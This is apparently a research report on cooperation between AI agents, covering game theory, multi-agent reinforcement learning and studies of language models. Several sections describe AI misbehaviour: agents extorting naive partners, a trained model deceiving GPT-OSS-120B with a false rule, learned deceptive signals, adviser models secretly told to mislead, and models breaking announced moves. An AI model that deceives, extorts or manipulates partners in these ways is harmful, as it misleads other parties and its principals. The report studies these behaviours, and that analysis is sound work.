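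A good record can still justify cooperation when the partner may have been updated. Suppose a perfect record convinces an agent that its partner hunts stag, but there is a probability *u* that a new version has since replaced the partner, and only half of new versions hunt stag. The agent should then assign a probability of 1 − *u*/2 to its partner hunting stag. In Aumann's stag hunt, this meets the required 7/8 as long as *u* is at most 1/4. An agent that knew when the last update took place could do better by giving less weight to older behavior. Identity schemes like the one in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, which let a stranger check which model and prompt are running, would make that possible.

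The other option is to attach the record to the principal. A company's name stays the same when its agents change, and a company that loses business when they cheat has a reason to control what it deploys. Such a record is a weaker guide to how a particular agent will behave, since the company may not fully understand the agent either. Companies can also be replaced, so reputation will not prevent cheating if a single act brings in more than it costs to found a new company.

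## Agents that learn to cooperate by reinforcement

A designer can write a rule such as tit-for-tat into an agent, but many agents learn their rules by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents this way in a shared environment. Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models. If two companies each train an agent to get good deals, the training may shape how the agents treat each other, whether or not anyone intended it.

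### Why separate learners drift into defection

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its parameters, written θ, are the numbers that determine the policy, such as the weights of a neural network. Training repeats a loop. The agents play some games, each estimates how its reward would change if it shifted its parameters slightly, and each takes a small step in the direction that raises its own reward fastest. That direction is called the gradient. If V₁(θ₁, θ₂) is agent 1's expected reward, a naive learner updates its parameters by the rule

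θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where δ is the step size and ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁. The rule treats θ₂ as a fixed part of the scenery, although the partner is making an update of its own at the same time.

Suppose two naive learners play the running dilemma once per game, with agent 1 cooperating with probability *x* and agent 2 with probability *y*. Agent 1's expected payoff is 1 + 2*y* − *x*, so its gradient with respect to *x* is −1 whatever *y* is. The same holds for agent 2, so both probabilities fall to zero, and two agents that started out cooperating end with 1 each instead of 2. Each agent gains 1 from its own move to defection but loses 2 from its partner's, because its gradient leaves out the partner's update.

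Repetition makes reciprocity possible, but naive learning tends to undermine it. Suppose that, over a long series of rounds, agent 1 cooperates with probability *r* after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects, while the partner cooperates in a share *y* of rounds. Agent 1 then averages 1 + (2 − *r*)*y* per round and the partner averages 1 + (2*r* − 1)*y*. While *r* is above 1/2, the partner earns more by cooperating more, and learns to do so. But agent 1 treats the partner's behaviour as fixed, so returning favours only lowers its payoff, and its gradient with respect to *r* is −*y*. Agent 1 therefore lowers *r*, and once *r* drops below 1/2 the partner learns to defect.

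In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied naive learners in games where cooperation is a pattern of behaviour over many steps. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and either can temporarily remove the other by hitting it twice with a beam. Firing the beam earns no points. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often if apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less often if apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two hunters both score if they are close together when one catches the prey, and they hunted together more when joint captures were worth more points. The payoffs from cooperative and uncooperative policies formed a prisoner's dilemma in both games, but one factor promoted cooperation in Gathering and discouraged it in Wolfpack, so the payoff table alone does not predict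 what learners will do.

The evidence so far suggests that starting from human text does not protect language models from this drift. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models against copies of themselves in three social dilemmas, and all of them ended up playing greedily. In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and the players' private hands of rock, paper or scissors determine who gets the higher value. Each player sends one message and then claims a number of coins. The players do best over time if they tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more have them all. The trained models reported their hands honestly and then claimed every coin.

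### Taking the partner's learning into account

If the trouble is that each agent ignores its partner's next update, one remedy is to include that update in the calculation. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method of this kind, known as LOLA. A LOLA agent supposes that its partner is about to take a naive learning step of size η, and chooses its own parameters to do well after that step. To a first approximation, its update is

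θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ[∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂].

The added term is the product of two factors. The first, ∇₂V₁, measures how agent 1's reward changes with the partner's parameters. The second, ∇₁∇₂V₂, measures how agent 1's parameters change the direction in which the partner learns.

In the reciprocity example, the added term is η × (2 − *r*) × 2. If *r* is 0.6, *y* is 0.5 and η is 0.4, a naive learner's gradient is −0.5, so the learner becomes less reciprocal. For a LOLA agent, the added term of 1.12 raises the gradient to 0.62, so the agent becomes more reciprocal. In the one-shot dilemma, the added term is zero because agent 1's move changes the partner's reward but not whether the partner gains by defecting.

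Foerster and colleagues tested the method on a repeated prisoner's dilemma that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent paired with a naive learner got −1.28 and the naive learner got −1.54, both better than two naive learners would get.

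These results depend on information that an agent would not normally have about a stranger. LOLA uses the partner's exact parameters and reward function, and assumes that the partner learns naively, with a known step size. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the need for exact parameters by having each agent estimate its partner's policy from observed moves. They tried this in a game where two agents collect coloured coins, and an agent loses 2 points when its partner takes a coin of the agent's colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, and those that had to estimate them did so about 60 per cent of the time. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

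LOLA assumes that its partner is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return, and proposes a version in which the two agents' assumptions about each other are consistent. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) also argues that LOLA sometimes fails to converge because it expects a compliant partner. According to *LOQA* (2024), the 2018 paper's remedy is to blend LOLA with a more stable method that has strong theoretical guarantees of convergence.

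LOLA is also impractical for language models, because the computing resources it needs grow with the square of the number of parameters. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, avoided this by having one agent update less often than its partner. This "shaper", a small Gemma model, played five episodes of 20 rounds against a naive learner that updated after every episode. The shaper's prompt contained a running count of past outcomes, and it updated only after all five episodes, so its reward reflected how its behaviour had changed the partner. Two naive learners had ended in mutual defection. The shaper steered its partner into outcomes that the shaper could exploit in the prisoner's dilemma, and towards better joint results in the stag hunt. Partners can therefore train an agent that keeps learning from its interactions.

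Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that needs less computation, to language models. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average result in that situation. The method rewards actions that help the partner when the agent's own recent advantages have been positive, and actions that hurt the partner when they have been negative, which amounts to reciprocity. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Qwen models trained this way earned 2.96 per round with each other, compared with 1.0 when the researchers removed this added reward. The training still uses the partner's advantages, so two rival companies would have to share them with each other, although the finished agent does not need them.

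### From extortion to cooperation

It is not obvious why an agent that shapes its partner for its own benefit should end up cooperating. In the reciprocity example, agent 1 can set *r* at 0.6. The partner then learns to cooperate in every round, because each time it cooperates it gives up 1 and gets back 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average. Agent 1 then averages 2.4 per round and the partner only 1.2. Game theorists call this extortion, because the partner does better by accepting unfair terms than by defecting.

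In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found that agents aware of their partners' learning extort naive learners. When two extortionists then trained against each other, both became cooperative, because each rewarded the other for cooperating more. But groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because no agent updated quickly enough for the others to see how their actions affected its learning. Groups that also contained naive learners reached cooperation. The learning-aware agents moved from defection to extortion by playing against naive learners, then from extortion to cooperation by playing against each other.

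The same account explains when LOLA works. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its actual partner's parameters. Two LOLA agents learn to cooperate if they look only a few learning steps ahead, because the simulated learner still resembles the partner. If they look many steps ahead, the resemblance fades, and both agents earn little because they are in effect trying to extort the simulated learner instead of their actual partner.

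### Inferring the partner during the game

Dividing agents into fast naive learners and slow learning-aware ones is artificial, and companies that train their agents separately could not arrange it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed that one kind of agent can fill both roles. Their agents use sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of a game before choosing each move. Such a network can adapt to a partner during a game without changing its parameters, an ability called in-context learning that language models also have.

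The game was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs were those of the running dilemma minus 1, so mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection gave each 0. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learning agents were not told which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from the partner's moves.

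Weis and colleagues trained agents by two methods. The first, advantage actor-critic, is a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly according to reward. The second, predictive policy improvement, is new. It trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward in recorded games, beginning with 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours actions with better simulated results. The agent plays more games with this improved policy, retrains on the enlarged record, and repeats the process 30 times.

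Across ten repetitions with different random starting values, agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with other learning agents. Training ended in mutual defection when the researchers told agents at the start of each game which fixed strategy they faced, or that they faced another learner. It also ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the fixed strategies and left only learning agents. For the predictive agents, this removal also changed the starting data to games of purely random moves, which may have contributed to the result. But the actor-critic agents, which had no such starting data, defected too.

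A sequence of further experiments supports an explanation:

1. The researchers trained a predictive agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify a partner's strategy within the game and to move towards the best reply.
2. They froze that agent, so that its parameters no longer changed, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. Because the frozen agent adjusted its play to whatever paid best, the new agent could make unequal cooperation its best option.
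3. They took two extortionists and trained them against each other. Within each game, each pushed the other towards more cooperation, and the parameter updates then made that cooperation lasting.

When agents train against a mixture of partners, the partners with fixed strategies keep them adaptable. Being adaptable leaves the agents open to extortion, and when they try to extort each other, they learn to cooperate. Early in training, the agents did try to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more as it went on.

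This also suggests why telling agents who they faced harmed cooperation. An agent that knows which fixed strategy it faces can play the best reply from the first move, so it does not need to learn to adapt. If it does not adapt, its partner cannot shape its behaviour, and the reason to reciprocate disappears. Uncertainty about the partner therefore helped cooperation, as it did in the finite games that Kreps and colleagues analysed. Verifying a partner's type may still help trained agents, but routinely giving agents this information during training could leave them unable to reciprocate.

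Not every kind of variety among partners leads to cooperation. Piche and colleagues had some of their language models play against stored earlier versions of the same models, without the Advantage Alignment term, and the models still became greedy in every run.

The mechanism is less reliable than the main result implies. When two actor-critic extortionists trained against each other, they first moved towards cooperation, but with some random seeds they later returned to defection. Weis and colleagues prove that predictive agents have equilibria, in which each agent's model is the best available predictor of the behaviour it leads to, but they do not prove that these equilibria are cooperative. The experiments used small networks and only one game. The researchers expect the approach to scale because large language models already learn in context and have seen many kinds of behaviour, but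 they did not test this.

### Building reciprocity into the learner

An alternative is to give the learner separate cooperative and hostile policies and a rule for switching between them. *Cooperation without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that observe only their own rewards. Each agent learns a Q-function, which estimates the long-run reward from each combination of its own action and its partner's. It also learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its actions.

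The agent then estimates the partner's future payoff by swapping the two players' actions in its own Q-function. Its cooperative policy maximises its own estimated payoff plus α times the partner's, while its hostile policy subtracts the partner's share. In the running dilemma, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. If the partner's predicted move is the same either way, the cooperative policy therefore cooperates whenever α is above 1/2.

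The switching rule keeps a running total of how far the partner's actions fall short of what a cooperative partner would have done. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses its hostile policy for a set number of steps, then clears the total and cooperates again. A single accident need not start mutual retaliation, because small shortfalls have to add up first.

Morri and colleagues paired their agent with one trained by proximal policy optimisation, a standard form of reinforcement learning. In their prisoner's dilemma, two standard learners earned a total of 2 per round out of a possible 6. A reciprocal agent without the switch earned 0.7 while its partner exploited it and earned 3.7. With the switch, the total rose to 5.99, even though both agents were learning from scratch. In the stag hunt, the total rose from 4 to 7.98 out of 8. The switch helped less in a game where agents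 must share the work of cleaning a river so that apples will grow. Pairs with the switching agent averaged 16 in this game and pairs with the purely cooperative one averaged 18, with wide variation between runs. The switching agent often punished its partner by freezing it, which stopped the partner from cleaning.

This method requires much less knowledge of the partner than LOLA does, but it assumes that the partner ranks outcomes as the agent does. The agents still cooperated when one player's payoffs differed in size from the other's, as long as both players preferred exploiting their partner to mutual cooperation, mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and mutual defection to being exploited. If the partner wants something else, the agent may misjudge both the partner's reward and what counts as cooperation. The formula for training the policy also contains the partner's own policy,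 which seems to conflict with the claim that the method needs no access to it. Presumably the agent's predictions could be used instead.

In Weis and colleagues' work, reciprocity emerges from training, whereas here the designers choose the threshold and the length of the punishment. That makes the agent easier for its principal to understand and correct, but they have to choose settings that suit partners the agent has not met.

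### When the partner's incentives are uncertain

In most of these experiments, the agents faced the same kind of game throughout training. Real agents may not know whether their interests and a partner's are opposed, partly aligned or fully aligned. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, using a two-player public goods game. Each player has four coins and can keep them or put them in a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor *f* and splits it equally. A player who contributes four coins gets 2*f* coins back from them, so contributing benefits that player only if *f* is above 2. The pair as a whole gains from contributions whenever *f* is above 1.

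Ten agents trained two at a time on games with *f* between 0.5 and 3.5. In some experiments they saw the true value of *f*, and in others a reading with a large random error (a standard deviation of 2). Another treatment based 90 per cent of an agent's reward on what it would have earned by playing against itself. The table gives the percentage of moves that were contributions, averaged over 20 runs. The fourth column gives the calculated percentage for an agent that cared only about its own coins and made the best use of each noisy reading, which means contributing when the reading is above 2.

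| True factor | Factor known | Noisy reading | Best selfish use of noisy reading | Noisy reading, self-play reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 9 | 23 | 31 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 12 | 31 | 36 |
| 1.5 | 78 | 16 | 40 | 45 |
| 3.5 | 98 | 40 | 77 | 78 |

The fall from 98 to 40 per cent is the most informative, since at a factor of 3.5 each agent gains by contributing whatever the other does. Noise makes some mistakes unavoidable, but the learners contributed only about half as often as the benchmark, which is less than their information justified. The fall from 78 to 16 per cent is harder to interpret because selfish agents should not have contributed at a factor of 1.5 in the first place. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the learning algorithm, or the large share of cooperative games in training, may explain why they did. The self-play reward brought contributions close to the benchmark or slightly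 above it, including in games where contributing was a waste.

Reputation also helped. Under noise, the stern judging rule raised contributions to 33 per cent at a factor of 1.5 and 65 per cent at 3.5. But the system that assigned reputations had access to the true factor, so it could avoid penalising agents for not contributing when the factor was below 1. In a marketplace, the reputation system would often have no better information about the factor than the agents.

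Training can also vary agents' incentives. Bowen Baker's *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020) had agents share varying amounts of reward with one another and made them uncertain, to different degrees, about who shared with whom. An agent then had to judge from a partner's behaviour whether the partner had a stake in its success. Reciprocity, reputation and teams emerged, and the agents' total reward rose. Weis and colleagues later varied the partners' strategies instead of their incentives, but agents in both studies had a reason to learn about their partners from how they behaved.

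When the situation changes, an agent's prediction of its partner's moves may fail, but knowledge of the partner's goal can still be useful. Researchers who study ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must work with unfamiliar teammates, often infer goals with Bayes' rule. The agent lists possible goals, works out how likely the observed moves would be under each, and adjusts its beliefs. But different goals can lead to the same moves. In Aumann's stag hunt, suppose 20 per cent of partners have a hidden instruction always to hunt hare, and the rest are ordinary but wary, and hunt hare 90 per cent of the time. After a partner hunts hare three times in a row, the probability that it has the hidden instruction rises only to about 26 per cent.

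The agent can learn much more by hunting stag first and letting the partner see this. An ordinary partner will then join in, because that pays 9 instead of 8, while one with the hidden instruction will still hunt hare, so a single trial is enough to tell them apart. In this example, hunting stag first also has a slightly higher expected payoff than hunting hare (0.8 × 9 = 7.2, compared with 7.08). However, as with small first deals, a partner that expects a larger payoff later can pass the test by imitating an ordinary agent.

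### Partners never met in training

Most agents in these studies cooperated with partners trained alongside them or by the same method, which is weak evidence of how they would treat a stranger. Piche and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this. They used Trust-and-Split, a game in which full cooperation yields about 50 per round on average and mutual greed yields 27.5, to compare their Advantage Alignment agents with agents trained to maximise both players' total reward. The total-reward agents earned 49.9 with each other but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6. Advantage Alignment agents earned 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against greedy agents, which earned 30.0. They gave up some of the gains from cooperation in return for protection against exploitation. They also exploited unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to their partners' 37.1.

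The researchers then trained new agents to beat fixed ones. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger language model run with little reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter model began to win after about 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. Against the Advantage Alignment agents, new learners found no way to gain by exploiting them and learned to cooperate.

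Prompting did not adequately replace this training. Models told to reciprocate played much like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is a labelled move, but did not cooperate robustly in the two games about dividing goods, where an agent has to judge whether a claim of seven coins is greedy. A one-sentence rule may therefore protect a principal less well in real negotiations than in the prisoner's dilemma.

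The training does not yet work reliably across runs or models. Two of the eight runs with Qwen ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text under the same settings. The researchers also tested only two players at a time, and only on the games used in training.

Agents that cooperate with one kind of stranger may exploit another. Meulemans and colleagues' agents had to learn from experience what kind of partner they were facing. They cooperated with partners as capable as themselves and extorted naive ones. In a river-cleaning game, they got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, although those partners still earned more than they did when paired with agents trained by other methods. A large firm's agent might likewise cooperate with equally capable agents but exploit a small firm's simpler one.

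The partner must also be able to respond. Many of these methods work by changing what a partner learns between games, but a deployed language model usually keeps the same parameters from one deal to the next. Punishment can affect such a model only if it adapts within the exchange or carries a memory of it into the next one. Otherwise, a reciprocal agent can limit its own losses but cannot teach its partner to cooperate.

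## Promises and signals between agents

Reputations and learned reciprocity take many encounters to develop. Two agents that meet for a single deal can still exchange messages before they act, but the receiver learns something from a message only if some kinds of partner are more likely to send it than others. If stag hunters and hare hunters make the same promise equally often, an agent in Aumann's stag hunt that was 80 per cent sure that its partner would hunt stag should remain 80 per cent sure after hearing the promise, and so should hunt hare.

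### When a free message carries information

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate the basic condition for a credible message with a firm that has two jobs, one suited to a person of high ability and the other to a person of low ability. The applicant, Sally, knows her ability, but the firm does not. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she will say which one suits her, and the firm can believe her. If she wants the high-ability job whatever her ability, because it pays better, she will always claim high ability, and the firm learns nothing from the claim. Her message is credible in the first case because she wants the firm to believe it only when it is true, which Farrell and Rabin call self-signalling.

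Most bargaining lies between these extremes. In a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, which Farrell and Rabin describe, the sender wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. For example, suppose a selling agent's company can deliver anywhere from 0 to 100 servers, with every number equally likely, and the agent wants the buyer's estimate to be 10 higher than the truth. The buyer cannot trust an exact figure, because if it subtracted 10, the seller would add another 10. But the seller can be truthful if it reports only "under 30" or "over 30", which the buyer will take to mean about 15 or 65. A seller with 25 servers would like the buyer to estimate 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it reports "under 30". A seller with 35 would like an estimate of 45, which is closer to 65, so it reports "over 30". If sellers wanted to exaggerate by 25 or more, no dividing line would keep them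 honest.

In the running dilemma, an agent wants its partner to cooperate whether or not it plans to cooperate itself. If the partner believes its promise to cooperate and cooperates in return, an agent that plans to defect gets 3 instead of 1, and one that plans to cooperate gets 2 instead of 0. Both will make the promise, so the partner learns nothing from it.

### Aumann's objection

Promises seem more likely to work in the stag hunt. If a player promises to hunt stag and expects its partner to believe it, the player does best by keeping its word, since it gets 9 from stag and 8 from hare. Aumann objected that a player set on hare will make the same promise, because it too gains if its partner hunts stag. The receiver therefore learns only that the sender wants it to hunt stag, which it already knew.

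Joseph Farrell replied in 1988 that the objection is compelling if the sender chooses its move before its message. If the sender speaks first, the outcome is less clear, because a sender that expects the receiver to believe its message has a reason to hunt stag.

Charness tested both orders with students. In Aumann's game, when one player in each pair sent a written note before either chose, both hunted stag in 86 per cent of pairings, against 17 per cent without notes. Charness tested the reverse order in a slightly safer game, where a lone stag hunter gets 1 instead of 0. Both players hunted stag in 88 per cent of pairings when the note came first, 38 per cent when the sender had to commit to a move before writing, and 13 per cent without notes. The 38 per cent is an average across six groups that differed widely, with two hunting stag nearly every time and two soon settling on hare.

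In Aumann's game, senders who announced that they would hunt stag did so in 79 of 89 cases, or 89 per cent. This is just above the 87.5 per cent threshold at which receivers were right to believe the notes.

An earlier experiment in Manchester had very different results. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had both players announce their intentions by computer at the same time. In a control game, where a hare hunter does not care what its partner does, announcements raised joint stag hunting from 2 to 70 per cent. In a game of Aumann's type, also with a threshold of 7/8, they raised it only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent. Players announced stag about equally often in both games. Those who announced it then hunted stag 87 per cent of the time in the control game, but only 45 per cent of the time in the Aumann-type game, where believing the announcement would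 therefore have been a mistake.

The payoffs alone cannot explain the gap between the two studies. When Charness used the Manchester payoffs in Barcelona with one-way notes, both players chose stag in 84 per cent of pairings. The difference may come from whether one or both players sent messages, whether they wrote by hand or used a computer, or which students took part. The temptation Aumann identified is real, but how many people give in to it seems to vary a great deal, so an agent would need evidence about the population it is dealing with. Past conduct can provide some. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, another experiment with people, found that when a game's incentives make messages hard to believe, seeing a partner's previous move worked better than receiving a message.

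### Signals with a price

An agent can answer Aumann's objection by publicly giving something up before it moves. In the stag hunt, hunting hare earns at least 7. An agent that gives up 1.5 and then hunts hare ends with at most 6.5, so it would have done better to hunt hare without the sacrifice. If it gives up 1.5 and both agents hunt stag, it ends with 7.5. A partner that sees the sacrifice can therefore conclude that the agent intends to hunt stag. Any sacrifice between 1 and 2 would work. Charness mentions an experiment that auctioned the right to play a group coordination game. Groups converged strongly on the best equilibrium after the auction and never did without it, although the bidding may also have selected the more optimistic players.

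In the dilemma used throughout this report, a costly signal has to separate agents that will stay from agents that will cheat and leave. For example, one agent expects to play five rounds, while another's principal will shut it down after one. A partner that trusts the agent it is playing with cooperates until that agent defects, and otherwise defects in every round.

| | Payoff if trusted | Payoff if not trusted | Value of trust |
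|---|---|---|---|
| Expects five rounds, cooperates | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Leaves after one round, defects | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A sincere agent that plans to stay gains by paying a non-refundable fee of 3, but one that plans to cheat and leave does not. Any fee between 2 and 5 separates them, and the best is just above 2 because the sincere agent loses whatever it pays. If cheating a trusting partner yielded 7 instead of 3, trust would be worth 6 to the cheat, and any fee high enough to deter it would also deter the sincere agent. Fees therefore help little where a single betrayal is very profitable, such as when a supplier can disappear with a large prepayment.

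The agent must also pay for the signal again with each partner. If a cheat can buy a certificate once for 3 and show it to ten partners, it gains 20 from the certificate. Whoever decides to send the signal must also care about what is given up. An agent told only to close the deal might spend its principal's money, or reveal its principal's secrets, as proof of goodwill without counting either as a loss.

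Software agents could send several signals of this kind. An agent could post a deposit that a third party keeps if the agent defects. This costs an honest agent much less than a fee, since the agent gets the deposit back, but somebody has to establish who defected, which makes the deposit partly a contract. An agent could also give up access. For example, a selling agent could surrender its permission to resell stock reserved for the buyer. This reduces what it could gain by cheating, provided the buyer can check that the permission is gone and that the agent cannot recover it.

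*Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of the field, treats verifiable information separately from both costly signals and cheap talk. A log is verifiable in this sense if an agent can withhold it but cannot forge it. Agents with clean logs will show them, so a partner has reason to suspect agents that don't. This depends on someone else keeping the log, because an agent can forge a log it writes about itself.

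Text is the easiest signal for an LLM agent to fake. A long, careful letter is some evidence of a person's commitment because it took an evening to write, but a language model can write a thousand of them in that time. An agent can also easily fake a description of its own reasoning, a copy of its system prompt, or a report of how similar it is to its partner.

### Confirmations that never settle the matter

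Two honest agents can also fail to cooperate because neither is sure that its messages arrive. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows how serious this problem can be. In a version with Aumann's payoffs, there is a stag on half of all days, and on the others anyone hunting stag gets nothing. Only agent A can see whether there is a stag. If there is, A's system emails B's, B's system automatically confirms, A's system confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost, which happens to one message in a hundred.

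1. If B has received nothing, there is almost certainly no stag, so B hunts hare.
2. Suppose A has sent its email but received no confirmation. Either the email was lost or B's confirmation was. The first is slightly more likely, since B can only confirm an email that arrived. A therefore thinks it more likely than not that B has received nothing and will hunt hare. Hunting stag requires 7/8 confidence, so A hunts hare, although it knows there is a stag.
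3. Suppose B has received the email but no reply to its confirmation. It must think it more likely than not that A never got the confirmation and will hunt hare, so B hunts hare too.

The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations, so the agents never hunt stag. Each confirmation adds a level of "A knows that B knows", but common knowledge requires infinitely many levels.

Coordination fails because the exchange of confirmations is open-ended. With a single email and no confirmations, A could hunt stag after sending it and B after receiving it, and A would be 99 per cent sure that B would hunt stag. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* shows that players can also coordinate if a mediator informs both in the same way and messages fail rarely enough. With Aumann's payoffs, the mediator could lose up to one message in eight. But *Faulty Communication*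 finds that Rubinstein's result survives more realistic timing and larger numbers of players, and possibly even letting players choose whether to communicate. A protocol for agents should therefore specify in advance which message completes an agreement. Agents that reason only a few steps ahead might coordinate anyway, since the argument against coordinating works only if they follow the chain back to the first email.

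### Learned messages when one side knows more

The agents described so far shared a language. In *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2023) studied reinforcement learners that had to develop their own. The agents played the two-player public goods game described earlier, in which a selfish agent should contribute its four coins only if the factor that multiplies the pot is above 2. One agent saw the true factor, while the other saw it with a large random error (standard deviation 2). The informed agent could send a symbol with no fixed meaning before both acted. The table gives the percentage of moves that were contributions, averaged over 80 runs.

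| True factor | Informed, no messages | Informed, messages | Uncertain, no messages | Uncertain, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 9 | 17 | 95 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 17 | 36 | 96 |
| 2.5 | 100 | 89 | 61 | 97 |
| 3.5 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 97 |

The messages led the uncertain agent to contribute when that was worthwhile, but also when it was not. At a factor of 0.5, an agent that contributes alone ends with 1 coin instead of 4, and its partner ends with 5. Averaged over the four factors, these rates imply that messages raised the informed agent's earnings from about 7.5 to 8.7 coins and lowered the uncertain agent's from 7.5 to 6.9. The uncertain agent would have done better to ignore the messages. It may have failed to learn this because training included an extra incentive to respond to them.

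An uncertain agent that also kept a statistical model of the factors it had seen was harder to deceive. At a factor of 0.5, messages raised its contributions only from 36 to 47 per cent. The model did not protect such agents in games with two uncertain agents and one informed one, where messages raised their contributions from 33 to 77 per cent.

When both agents were uncertain and kept a model, their messages became reliable. At a factor of 1.5, where each agent gains by keeping its coins but the pair gains from contributions, messages raised contributions from 16 to 65 per cent. *Learning in public goods games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reached the same two conclusions, that communication helps when everyone is equally uncertain and is deceptive when one side knows more. But the 2023 experiments gave agents much more accurate readings when both were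 uncertain (standard deviation 0.5), so the improvement may not be due to equal uncertainty alone.

### How language models judge an interested adviser

A language model has an advantage over those learners because it can reason about why a partner would say something. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use this advantage. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, were given one of three kinds of task. They had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, pick the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam, or identify which of four code changes really fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 had the right answer and sent them advice, under hidden instructions to either help or mislead.

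Without advice, the models solved about 71 per cent of the tasks. Good advice raised this to 91 per cent, and bad advice lowered it to about 31 per cent. Being good at a task did not reliably protect a model from bad advice. Bad advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by 75 percentage points in the website task but by only 10 in the coding task.

The models evidently had much of the judgement they needed to tell good advice from bad, but they did not apply it unprompted. When Robinson and colleagues had them rate each recommended action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal) before acting, the ratings averaged −0.47 for bad advice and 0.54 for good.

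The researchers tried two remedies. One was a warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative. The other, which they call a vigilance harness, splits the decision into separate queries. One extracts the recommended action from the advice, another rates that action without seeing the arguments for it, and a third chooses an action with no advice at all. The harness keeps a running estimate of how helpful the adviser is, starting at 0.5, and lets the advice override the model's own choice only when that estimate exceeds the model's skill at the task. These are the approximate success rates, calculated from the reported averages:

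| | Bad advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31 | 91 |
| Warning in the prompt | 49 | 76 |
| Vigilance harness | 67 | 74 |

With the harness, models did almost as well as they would have done alone (71 per cent), whatever the adviser's motives. Most of the benefit of good advice was therefore lost, although Robinson and colleagues describe the harness as largely retaining it. This is because, with their settings, a first rating of *v* above zero raises the estimate of the adviser to only 0.5 + *v*²/4. A model with a skill of 0.7 therefore accepts contrary advice on its first decision only if *v* is above 0.89, far higher than the average rating of good advice, and the shopping and coding tasks had only one decision. For a capable agent facing an unknown adviser, the harness is close to a rule of ignoring advice. That may well be the right policy when bad advice does twice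 as much harm as good advice does good, though 24 tasks are too few to settle it.

### Whether language models keep their word

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models which move it and the other players had publicly announced in a one-shot game, then asked for its real move. On average, the models departed from their announced move in 56.6 per cent of cases, ranging from 29.4 per cent for the small Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

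That average overstates the models' readiness to betray. The researchers wrote the announcements, so the models were not breaking promises they had chosen to make, and the prompt told them to maximise their own payout. Many departures also hurt nobody. Models departed from the announcement 72.9 per cent of the time when they could gain without harming the group, but only 38.4 per cent of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense.

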